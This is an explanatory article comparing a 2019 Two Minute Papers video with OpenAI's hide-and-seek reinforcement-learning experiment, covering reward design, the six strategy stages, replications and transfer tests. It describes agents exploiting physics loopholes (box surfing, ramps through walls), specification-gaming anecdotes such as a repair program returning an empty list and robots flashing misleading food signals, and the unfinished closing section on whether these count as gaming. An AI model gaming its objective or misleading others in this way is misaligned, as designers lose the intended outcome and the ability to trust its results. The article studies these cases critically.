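# Two Minute Papers on OpenAI's Hide-and-Seek Agents: The 2019 Video and the Experiment It Describes

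## The video, its maker and the ideas it assumes

"OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!" is a 2019 video in Two Minute Papers, a YouTube series in which the computer-graphics researcher Károly Zsolnai-Fehér explains scientific papers to a general audience. The video runs for just over six minutes and presents an experiment by OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT. In the experiment, simulated players learned hide-and-seek only from the results of their own games. Over hundreds of millions of games, they began to barricade themselves behind boxes, use ramps to get over walls and ride around on top of a box. The video's title refers to the box-riding, which the game's programmers had not foreseen. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have since used it as a common example of a machine exploiting a loophole.

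### Publication and reach

OpenAI released the work in two forms. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment for specialists. The seven researchers posted the paper on 17 September 2019 and revised it on 11 February 2020. *Emergent tool use*, a post on OpenAI's website, describes the experiment for a wider public. The video's description calls its source a paper but links to the post. The experiment was already news when the video appeared. On the day OpenAI released the work, Baker (2019) listed coverage in the Financial Times, Vox, MIT Technology Review and New Scientist, among others, in *Hide_and_seek*, a short note on his own site.

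The exact day Zsolnai-Fehér uploaded the video is unconfirmed, but it cannot be earlier than OpenAI's release. The machine-learning data site Hugging Face hosts an undated collection of the series' descriptions and transcripts. The collection seems to run from newest to oldest, and it lists the hide-and-seek video after one on OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot, another project of that autumn, so the hide-and-seek video is probably older. A thread on the forum Tildes, *openai plays hide and seek and breaks the game*, also fits 2019, because one participant says that F.E.A.R., a game from 2005, came out fourteen years ago. Speech-recognition software produced the video's transcript, which contains errors such as "semi-rendal movements" for "semi-random movements", but the meaning is rarely in doubt.

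Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, sponsored the video. The company's message fills roughly the last forty seconds and names OpenAI among the users of its product. The Rubik's Cube video has the same list of users, so the mention of OpenAI looks like standard advertising copy.

There is no reliable dated view count for the video. On 16 September 2025, vidIQ's *YouTube Top Charts* (2025) listed the channel with 1.69 million subscribers and 155,178,394 views across about a thousand videos. Summify's *Two Minute Papers*, a page whose newest listed video dates from 1 June 2026, gives 1.8 million subscribers. Both counts come years after the video, so they are a poor guide to its audience in 2019.

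Some records of that audience survive. In May 2020, Net Literacy's *from openai openai plays hide and seek and breaks the game* (2020) listed the video among recommended AI resources. The blurb repeats the narrator's adjectives ("magnificent and weird") but describes two agents instead of two teams. On Tildes, one participant thought the video was the quickest way for a technically minded person to see what was interesting about the work, but found OpenAI's own film more approachable. Another admitted starting to see the players "as living beings instead of a computer program".

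### Zsolnai-Fehér and Two Minute Papers

Zsolnai-Fehér is Hungarian and trained in the computer graphics unit of the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien). His field is rendering, the calculation of realistic images from a description of a scene, and in particular light transport, the study of the paths light takes to the viewer. His university page lists a four-month project at Disney Research Zürich in 2013, a prize-winning technique called separable subsurface scattering, for materials such as skin that light partly enters, and a 2018 paper on synthesising materials that made the cover of a leading graphics journal. None of the research listed there concerns the kind of machine learning behind the hide-and-seek players, so he came to OpenAI's paper from a neighbouring field, though he knows simulated physics well.

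Zsolnai-Fehér started the series in 2015 as what he calls a small experiment in sharing his excitement about new research. In a May 2016 post he reported, with some astonishment, a million views within the first year. The purpose given on the Two Minute Papers website is "Research papers are for experts, Two Minute Papers are for everyone." Because of this work, he also spoke to political decision-makers about the state of AI at the European Political Strategy Centre in Brussels in 2018, and about making AI accountable at a NATO conference in Riga in 2019.

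The format changes little from one video to the next. Zsolnai-Fehér greets his viewers as "Fellow Scholars", states the problem a paper addresses, talks over footage of the results and finishes with a sponsor's message and his thanks. Despite the channel's name, the videos he made around this time last between four and a half and six minutes. He often mentions a paper's limitations. In the Rubik's Cube video, he says that the robot hand succeeds about 60% of the time in simpler cases and 20% of the time in the hardest ones. The hide-and-seek video has no such passage. Nearly four of its six minutes cover the players' successive strategies, under chapter titles such as "They learned what?!" and "It gets even weirder".

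Near the end he explains why he chose the paper. He tells viewers that his mission is to "showcase beautiful works that light a fire in people", and he counts this paper among them, praising its idea, unexpected results and crisp presentation. It is fair to judge the video by that aim, which differs from a reviewer's. The aim does mean that viewers hear more about what is strange in the results than about how OpenAI obtained them.

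### The terms, by way of a children's game

The narrator says that the players learn from previous experience but does not explain how, and never uses the terms "reward", "reinforcement learning" or "self-play". Viewers can enjoy the video without these terms, but they need some vocabulary to judge its claims. An ordinary game of hide-and-seek in a furnished house is enough to explain that vocabulary.

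In OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek, each player is an *agent*, a simulated player controlled by a trained neural network. The network is a large mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers determine how the agent responds to what it observes. The agents form two teams, blue *hiders* and red *seekers*. According to the technology publisher Packt, they can grab and move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

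*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The children could learn the game this way if no adult explained it and they heard only a running score. They would try things more or less at random and repeat whatever raised the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

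The *reward* is the numerical score that training is meant to increase. In OpenAI's game, it depends on whether the seekers can see any hider. A child hiding under this rule would earn points for staying out of sight behind a sofa, but not for dragging it across the door.

One complete game is an *episode*, which the video calls a "round". An episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% are the *preparation phase*, which corresponds to the count with closed eyes. During this phase, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns any reward. According to *AgentGarten* (2026), a paper that restages the game with newer AI, OpenAI's agents played roughly 25 million episodes before they built shelters.

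*Self-play* trains agents against copies of themselves, so that the opponents improve together. An agent that only ever played against a much weaker opponent would soon stop improving.

If one child discovers the wardrobe, the others learn to open wardrobes, and the hider has to think of something else. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of new problems that competing agents create for each other in this way, without a teacher. Zsolnai-Fehér calls it an arms race and compares it to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces, for example, artificial images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, so that each makes the other's task harder. In the experiment, this process produced six strategies and counterstrategies, and OpenAI reports that its researchers had not known the game allowed some of them.

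Self-play was well established by 2019. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of the AI company DeepMind describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained this way for 40 days. It arrived at the corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, and later replaced some of them with its own. Self-play programs for video games followed. A November 2019 article in Quanta Magazine mentions DeepMind's AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at Dota 2 that April. Igor Mordatch, who worked on hide-and-seek at OpenAI, told the magazine that games of this kind remain confined to restricted virtual worlds. Hide-and-seek is also virtual, but it has objects that have weight, block movement and can be used by the players.

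The last term, *specification gaming*, means behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. For example, a parent promises sweets to every child the seeker fails to find, and one child goes home. Dharna and colleagues' household robot would also be gaming its specification if its reward depended on how little clutter was visible and it stuffed everything into the wrong cabinets. It is less clear whether a seeker on a moving box counts, since that seeker does go on to find the hiders.

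### An earlier video on the same theme

Zsolnai-Fehér had made at least one earlier video about AI systems that found solutions their designers hadn't expected, *4 Experiments Where the AI Outsmarted Its Creators!* Readers joke about its elbow-walking and claw-smashing robots in Boing Boing's *AI finds solutions its creators didn't anticipate* (2018). The blog post behind that discussion is dated 4 May 2018, so the video was evidently out by then. Its examples come from digital evolution, a method that varies programs or robot controllers at random and breeds from those that score best. Joel Lehman and colleagues had collected many such stories from researchers, and *AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to their collection.

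Notes that a website made from the video's captions in 2026 preserve the four cases:

- A simulated robot had to walk with as little foot contact as possible. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, with no foot contact at all.
- A robot arm had to pick up a cube with a gripper that its designers had disabled. It struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, and then picked up the cube.
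- Robots with lights had to find food and avoid poison. They came to signal to each other where the food was, and after a change in the reward they flashed the food signal near the poison to mislead competitors.
- A program had to repair a faulty sorting routine, with a score for correct output. It made the routine return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order, and got a perfect score.

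The sorting program is clearly specification gaming, and the elbow-walker almost as clearly is. The robot arm is not, because it picked up the cube as its designers intended, though in a surprising way. The earlier video presents all four as AI outsmarting its creators, which is a looser idea, and the hide-and-seek video does the same. The notes also briefly mention an AI that used a bug in a physics simulation to gain an unfair advantage, the closest forerunner of the box-riding seekers.

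A University of Athens list of course videos includes the 2018 video and credits Zsolnai-Fehér by name. In response to the video, a reader on Boing Boing objected that an AI system does not "want" anything or "try" to get certain results, and that its behaviour, however unexpected, still comes from something people designed. The objection applies to much popular writing on the subject, and the reader was right that such words imply a mental life for which the experiments give no evidence. But they are hard to avoid in six minutes of lively narration, and Zsolnai-Fehér makes no attempt to avoid them in the hide-and-seek video, with its "resourceful little critters".

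It is uncertain whether Zsolnai-Fehér has returned to hide-and-seek since 2019. None of the 21 videos on Summify's page has the game in its title, but the page lists only about one in fifty of the channel's videos. Researchers have returned to the game. In the October 2026 version in *AgentGarten*, one hider and one seeker take turns, with the hider arranging the scene before the seeker acts. These agents receive only first-person images generated by a neural network, whereas OpenAI's agents received the state of the objects around them as data. The new agents act by writing short computer programs. They also start from a pretrained model that can reason about what happened in one attempt and revise its approach for the next, while OpenAI's agents began with random movements.

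## The experiment behind the video

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment dates from 2019. Baker and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted to show that competition under a very simple reward can lead agents to use objects as tools.

### The rules and the reward

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid objects move and collide. In the paper's main environment, called random rooms, every episode has a new layout of walls and rooms. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers, with two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated.

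Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine at every time step. It can move along the floor and turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. None of these actions lifts an agent off the floor, so it needs a ramp to get over a wall. An agent receives the position, speed and size of anything in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and 30 distance sensors measure how close its surroundings are on every side.

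At each scored step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see even one of them. The seekers get the opposite. Any agent that goes outside a square 18 metres across gets −10.

The preparation phase takes up the first 96 of the 240 steps, leaving 144 that are scored. If the hiders stay out of sight throughout, each hider finishes with +144 and each seeker with −144. If a seeker gets into the hiders' fort after 100 scored steps and keeps them in view for the remaining 44, each hider finishes with 100 − 44 = +56. That is 88 points lower, or two for every step in view. A seeker therefore gains by getting in sooner, even in a game it loses overall. Hiders gain by using the preparation phase to do anything that keeps the seekers out for longer, and building earns them no reward in any other way.

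### How the agents trained

Training uses two neural networks. A policy network chooses an agent's actions, and a value function estimates how much reward is still to come. In the reported experiments, all agents share one policy network, which plays both hiders and seekers and adapts to each role, so an agent's opponents are always exactly as experienced as it is. Agents with separate networks also reached all six stages, but needed more games.

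OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares the result of each action with the value function's prediction, then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain in the training objective, which limits how much a few lucky games can alter the network.

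Each time step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.998. A point earned at the first scored step therefore still has more than 80% of its value at the start of the preparation phase (0.998<sup>96</sup> ≈ 0.83). As a result, training can favour moving a box long before the move leads to any reward.

The value function is used only in training, where it receives the whole state of the game, including objects and opponents that the agent cannot see. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past the third of the six stages.

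### Six stages

At first the seekers chase and the hiders run. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to use the preparation phase to build forts. They push boxes together or against walls and lock them so the seekers cannot get in. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and climb over the top. Only about 10 million episodes later, the hiders counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they build.

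The researchers thought that ramp defence would be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million episodes, seekers began box surfing, in which they used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the hiders' shelter. In the sixth and last stage, the hiders learned to lock every box in the arena before building their shelter.

These counts are approximate. The paper also says that the standard set-up takes 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence, whereas the running total above gives 110 million. The stages are also hard to identify from the reward. The hiders' reward keeps falling even after they find the defence against surfing, probably because one or two hiders often lack the time to lock every box. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. The researchers instead tracked the stages by measuring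 how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Fort building shows up clearly in these figures, but box surfing appears only as a slight rise in box movement, so the recordings of play are important evidence for it.

### Why a seeker can ride a box

A person who stands on a crate and tries to walk it across a room gets nowhere. Their feet push the crate backwards as hard as the crate pushes them forwards, and without something outside to push against, person and crate stay put. The simulated seeker gets round this as follows:

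1. The hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena. Seekers cannot move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it.
2. A seeker drags an unlocked box up against the ramp.
3. It climbs the ramp and crosses onto the top of the box.
4. It grabs the box beneath it. In the simulator, grabbing binds the agent to the object for as long as the action lasts.
5. It moves. The movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and nothing pushes back on the box. The box is bound to the agent, so it slides along too.
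6. At the edge of the fort, the seeker lets itself down inside.

The fifth step depends on a gap in the rules. The programmers had made agents move by a force that doesn't push against anything, which matters little while an agent is on the floor but a great deal once it is holding the object it stands on. The sequence brings no reward until all of it succeeds, which helps to explain why it took hundreds of millions of games to appear.

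### How far the result depends on the set-up

The published curves average three independent training runs, each started from different random numbers. The paper also reports that some changes to the set-up stopped the progression early.

The agents' progress depended partly on the scale of training. Each update to the networks normally used a batch of 64,000 fragments of play, each ten time steps long. With half that batch size, agents needed roughly as many episodes to reach ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, they never reached it in the number of episodes allowed.

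Variety was another. In the table below, which gives the results of Baker and colleagues, the game becomes more uniform from top to bottom.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
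| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Walls seem to matter most. All three versions with random walls produced all six stages, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape, and no version without walls got past the fourth stage. In two of the versions that stopped at the second stage, the hiders ran away holding a box as a shield instead of building forts. Other details slowed the agents without necessarily stopping them. For example, the agents needed far more play when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team.

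The simpler quadrant environment, which the paper uses for illustration, has a single room in one corner with one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. Hiders block the doors with the boxes, and seekers bring the ramp to the outside wall. Agents can't lock the ramp here, so the hiders pull it into the room before they block the doors. This defence is the fourth and last stage of the progression.

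### Curiosity as an alternative, and tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for exploring. In the simplest version, the program counts how often the agent has met each situation and gives a reward of 0.1/√*N* for the *N*th visit. The reward therefore falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

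The outcome depended on what counted as a situation. When it was only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent travelled widely and kept moving boxes. With fuller descriptions of the scene, it moved much less and handled the boxes even less. A second method, which rewards an agent for situations that a neural network predicts badly, did slightly better with the full description. The researchers concluded that curiosity, unlike competition, needs a person to choose the interesting features in advance. This is a reasonable reading, but they measured only how far things moved. The further claim that hide-and-seek produces more human-like behaviour rests on watching agents build shelters in hide-and-seek and push objects around aimlessly when driven by curiosity.

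A harder question is whether the agents had learned anything they could use outside the game. The researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that had trained on curiosity and with agents that started from nothing. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover
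- moving boxes to marked sites

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind walls. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch but performed equally well by the end.

That last result is awkward because these agents build shelters in the game. In a further test, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages, though the final stage beat the first by 20% on the lock-and-return task. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that the agents could not use their building skill elsewhere after only a little extra training, and suggests that the skill is too entangled with the rest of what the network has learned. The forts are therefore an impressive solution to one game but not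 good evidence of a general ability to build.

### Other surprises

The agents found another loophole before box surfing. Dharna and colleagues report that the earliest versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. OpenAI's researchers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

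Later, hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. This came from a weakness in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. OpenAI also reported that seekers found a way to launch themselves upwards.

Some of the agents' surprising behavior didn't exploit flaws in the physics. Baker and colleagues tried several games with food. In one, hiders could earn extra points by eating while out of sight, and they built their forts around the food. In another, the food kept reappearing at different places in a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders built a fort around the whole square, but when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

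The hiders' strangest strategy appeared in a food-protection game with three hiders, two seekers and 50 pellets of food. Being seen no longer affected the score. Seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push both motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box once the others were clear.

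The researchers call this behaviour "completely surprising", and it still appeared when the rules changed. In the main version, hiders received a penalty for being close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, the trap appeared in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start, training took twice as long, and the hiders stayed away from the wall by pushing the seekers with a long box.

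### Later reimplementations

Other researchers have since reproduced the first four stages, but the reimplementations described here include no reports of box surfing or the defence against it. The evidence for those two stages still comes from OpenAI's own runs.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment most closely in *SRL*, a paper on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. They used the same game settings, network and PPO settings as OpenAI, and their agents went through chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. Training reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. When they doubled the size of the arena, reaching ramp defence took almost twice as long on the same hardware.

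In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) also reproduced all four stages of the quadrant environment, using half as much play as ordinary self-play needed. Their method starts many games partway through, from positions where the agents still have the most to learn, such as one with a hider already next to a box. Neither replication is fully independent, because Yi Wu, one of the seven researchers on the original paper, co-wrote both later papers.

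Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed the game much more. Their agents fly, so there are no ramps, and hiders earn a reward for closing a door or window. The paper reports chasing and fort building, but because hiders were rewarded for building forts, this is weak evidence about whether competition alone would produce them. The paper's claim of a large gain in speed is also mistaken. It compares 2.3 million steps to build shelters with 25 million steps for OpenAI, but OpenAI's figure is 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion steps.

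The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* built a shelter by the fourth round (20 games) and used a ramp by the tenth (50 games). Because these agents were pretrained, *AgentGarten* rightly warns against using the numbers to compare their efficiency directly with that of OpenAI's agents.

Repeating the full experiment would probably take much less computing time now. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game in Madrona, an engine that runs thousands of games at once on a single graphics card. It simulates 1.9 million time steps a second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's released version on the same computer. The team put the whole progression at 115 billion steps, or roughly 480 million episodes, and estimated that one card could complete it in about a day and a half, with the first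 forts and ramp use in under four hours. They based these estimates on the engine's speed and some preliminary training rather than a completed run. Madrona also uses its own physics code instead of MuJoCo's, so even a full run might not reproduce the box surfing.

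## How the video's account compares with the paper

Zsolnai-Fehér's account mostly agrees with the paper. He gets one number clearly wrong, attributes to the map an effect that the reward caused, and describes two separate training runs as though the same agents played in both. His omissions matter more than these errors. Hugging Face hosts his full narration, which lasts a little over five minutes before the sponsor's message.

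### The simple map

Zsolnai-Fehér begins with OpenAI's aim, which was to set two teams against each other and see what behaviour emerged, and he describes the result as an arms race. Baker and colleagues make the same comparison, citing the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs on evolutionary arms races, in which one species' advance changes the problems its neighbours face. The comparison with generative adversarial networks seems to be Zsolnai-Fehér's own. It is loose because those networks are trained for different tasks, while a single network plays both hiders and seekers here, but he claims only "a little" resemblance.

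He then says that everyone runs around aimlessly for "the first few million rounds", which is right for the map on screen. The doors and single ramp he goes on to describe belong to the quadrant environment, for which the paper gives no episode counts. *OpenAI*, a university course report by two computer science students, Ortega and Rodríguez (2019), lists counts for the "simple environment", evidently taken from the captions in OpenAI's post. In that list, hiders begin to block doors after 2.69 million episodes. The paper's much higher figure, 25 million episodes before the first forts, is for a different environment.

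Zsolnai-Fehér is less accurate when he says that random movement favours the seekers. According to the paper, the two teams earn similar rewards while they move at random, and the seekers pull ahead once they learn to chase.

### Whether hiders can win alone

After the hiders have learned to block the doors, Zsolnai-Fehér turns to what he calls "the coolest part". He says OpenAI's scientists deliberately designed the map so that hiders "cannot win alone" and have to collaborate.

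The paper doesn't support this as a statement about the map. In random rooms, a single hider was enough for all six stages, and the paper's picture of box surfing shows one hider who has locked both ramps and built a fort alone. These results don't settle the question for the quadrant environment, because Baker and colleagues report no games with a single hider there. Leroy's university lecture slides, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), list the teams in that environment as two hiders and two seekers. A teammate is useful when there are two doors to block and a ramp to fetch in 96 time steps. In one recorded game, one hider brings the ramp inside while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it across. But when the room has only one door, a single hider can block it with one box.

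The claim fits the reward much better. A hider loses a point whenever a teammate is in view, even if it is well hidden itself, so agents are, in the paper's words, "required to collaborate in order to succeed". Zsolnai-Fehér may well have had this in mind. If so, he mistook a scoring rule that applies on every map with more than one hider for a feature of this map.

### How many rounds later

Next, he says that the seekers discovered the ramp "about 10 million rounds later", which is a fair round number for the simple map. Ramp use starts there at 8.62 million episodes and the defence at 14.5 million, so the seekers' discovery falls between 6 and 12 million episodes after the first blocked doors. The number doesn't match the main text of the paper, where ramp use comes 75 million episodes after the first forts and the hiders take a further 10 million to find a defence.

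The last count in the narration does not match the published figures. After describing box surfing, Zsolnai-Fehér says that the hiders found their answer "a few hundred million rounds later". Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts box surfing at almost 390 million games and the defence at 458 million, a gap of about 70 million. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) puts the defence at 480 million, which would still make the gap only about 100 million. The long wait, of some 270 million games, came before box surfing. Separate counts for the simple map can't explain the discrepancy, because no box surfing happens there.

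The table compares the narration with the counts for both maps, in millions of episodes from the start of training. The figures for random rooms come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Strategy | Simple map (Ortega and Rodríguez) | Random rooms | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barricades | 2.69 | 25 | after "the first few million" |
| Ramp use | 8.62 | 100 | "about 10 million" after barricades |
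| Ramp defence | 14.5 | 110 | no count |
| Box surfing | absent | 380 | no count |
| Surf defence | absent | 458 | "a few hundred million" after surfing |

Other coverage was more muddled. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reports that hiders took the ramp indoors after around 85 million games. This is the defence on the simple map, but the figure fits neither map. Engadget seems to have read "another 75 million episodes" as a running total and added 10 million. An article republished by the World Economic Forum (2019) calls the game Polyworld, the name of a 1994 simulation that the paper cites as earlier work.

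### From stolen ramps to box surfing

Zsolnai-Fehér correctly says that the hiders' ramp defence depends on the seekers being frozen at the start. He adds that the seekers "apparently" cannot see during this time, but the paper says only that they cannot move. The hiders are safe because scoring hasn't started, so they aren't penalised for being seen. He also says of the ramp that the hiders "lock it away", which is true only in the everyday sense, since agents on this map can't lock ramps.

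The narrator then moves to "a different map", where "the seeker" notices that it can climb from a ramp onto a box. Training started afresh on this map. TechTalks, which follows OpenAI's own film of the experiment, describes agents in the larger world beginning again with random moves. The narrator is right to mention the change of map, but his sentence sounds as if the agents that had just learned to steal ramps brought their experience with them. He also skips the first four stages there, including the forts that hiders built in the open.

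His explanation of why surfing works is sound. Like the paper, he attributes it to the lack of a "check whether they are on the floor or not", and he omits only that the seeker is holding the box. He is also right that the move surprised the researchers. Baker told Inverse that they were "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge".

In the video, the hiders respond by learning to "separate all the ramps from the boxes". Separation alone would not help, because a seeker can drag a loose box back to a ramp. The hiders have to lock the boxes, and the narrator later says that they "lock down the remaining tools". He admires how well rehearsed the routine is, with "not a second of time left", and imagines the hiders telling the seekers that there is nothing they can do.

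The video describes games in which the defence works well enough, but the defence fails in many others. The video also omits the paper's footnote on the hiders' falling reward, so viewers see a final victory for the hiders when training was still moving the score towards the seekers.

### Other tricks and a promise of more

Zsolnai-Fehér then shows hiders throwing a ramp out of the arena and a seeker launching itself into the air, and says that these two tricks occurred in "a few isolated cases". According to Packt, the seeker did this by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. He may be right that these two tricks were rare, but the phrase gives a misleading idea of exploits in general. Baker and colleagues call their agents "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies" in the environment, and OpenAI writes in its post that agents find unintended ways to exploit an environment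 "quite often".

He also says that the system "can be extended and modded for many other tasks". That is true of the game, whose code OpenAI released and which the researchers turned into several variants, but much less true of the agents, whose skills carried over poorly to new tasks. To get the game running, Ortega and Rodríguez had to install older versions of several software packages, and they could then only watch agents that OpenAI had already trained.

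Zsolnai-Fehér's last remarks on the paper are accurate. The paper does compare competition with intrinsic motivation, though he doesn't give the result, and it uses what he calls circular convolutions. An agent's 30 distance sensors form a ring around it, and a circular convolution applies the same small calculation to each group of neighbouring sensors, treating the last sensor as a neighbour of the first. Leroy describes the same design. The main text of OpenAI's post doesn't mention it, so Zsolnai-Fehér had evidently looked at the paper as well.

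### What viewers don't hear

The video's most important omission is the reward. Zsolnai-Fehér says "While we look at the exact rules here" over footage, so viewers may have been able to read some of the rules, but he never says what the agents are rewarded for. The paper's main claim depends on this, and without it a viewer could reasonably suppose that OpenAI had rewarded the hiders for building. TechTalks, also writing for non-specialists, explains the point in a few sentences and calls it one of the interesting twists of the project.

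He doesn't mention randomisation either. "A different map" suggests one other arena, but the layout changed with every game. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021), a short item on a site for electronics hobbyists, notes how much longer behaviours took to develop in the changeable world. The table shows the same pattern, with each of the first three strategies taking roughly eight to twelve times as many games in random rooms. Variety slowed learning, but no agents got as far as box surfing without random walls. A viewer who knew this would see that the video's most famous moment depended on a particular training set-up as well as a loophole.

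The video also leaves out the weak transfer results, and this omission changes the impression most. The tests gave little support for the idea that the agents had acquired a general understanding of objects, which viewers might infer from watching them build forts, steal ramps and then seem to carry on learning in a new arena. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work trains agents for one niche or aims at the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never met, and the transfer results suggest that it trains them for one niche.

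A six-minute video has to leave out details such as batch sizes, but the hide-and-seek video could have explained the reward rule in one sentence. It also has no warning comparable to the one in Zsolnai-Fehér's video on OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot. There, he explains that an older algorithm works out the moves and the robot hand learns only to carry them out, and he asks viewers to remember that if they remember nothing else.

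### "Happy eyes"

Zsolnai-Fehér talks about the agents as if they were mischievous small animals. He points out the hiders' "happy eyes" as they carry off the ramp, and finds it "cheeky" that they build a shelter right beside the frozen seekers. He says the seekers "go, what?" when a ramp disappears.

OpenAI had encouraged this. Quanta Magazine reports that the programmers gave the agents oversized heads, wide smiles and bright eyes to make them easy to observe and to suit the game's playfulness. The faces are only in the rendering. Ortega and Rodríguez found the graphics in the released software "pretty more archaic" than those in the demonstration videos.

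This language is defensible as teaching, because a viewer has to follow a fast series of moves and countermoves, and "the hiders want the ramp out of reach" is a short way to predict what trained hiders will do. The researchers use similar words when they write that hiders "intentionally modify their environment". Zsolnai-Fehér also signals some of his jokes, as when he says he "almost" feels that the hiders are taunting the seekers. Unlike Engadget in its headline, he never accuses the agents of cheating, which would imply that they knew a rule and chose to break it.

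The objection to such language is that it gives a false idea of how the agents came by their strategies. "Why not just sneak out, steal the ramp" sounds like a plan someone thought of during a game. On the simple map, the hiders' defence appeared about 6 million games after the seekers first used the ramp. TechTalks points out that a person sees at once that a box in a doorway keeps others out, while these agents needed millions of attempts. The "cheeky" shelter may also have a duller explanation. Building next to the seekers carries no penalty, because they can't move and nobody is scoring yet, and it may save a trip.

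Two of the researchers were more careful about likening the agents to people. Mordatch told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear whether they organised their knowledge as people do. Baker thought they were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Zsolnai-Fehér's playful language does little harm when he is describing a finished strategy, but it does more when he uses it instead of explaining how the agents learned.

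Zsolnai-Fehér is equally cheerful about the exploits. He introduces the flying seeker with his catchphrase, "hold onto your papers", and follows it with "Man, what a paper." He never mentions AI safety, specification gaming or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, call the exploits "unwanted behaviors" and say that finding ways to generate environments without them is an important direction for research, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues.

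But this appeal takes up only two sentences near the end of the paper's main text, and in public the researchers sounded much more like Zsolnai-Fehér. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing was "exciting", and Engadget reports that he hopes such systems might one day solve problems that people can't.

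## Whether the agents' tricks are specification gaming

Box surfing fits the definition of specification gaming awkwardly, though writers on AI safety often cite it as an example. *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. A surfing seeker satisfies the objective, but it also finds the hiders, which is all a seeker is meant to do.

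### The boat and the box

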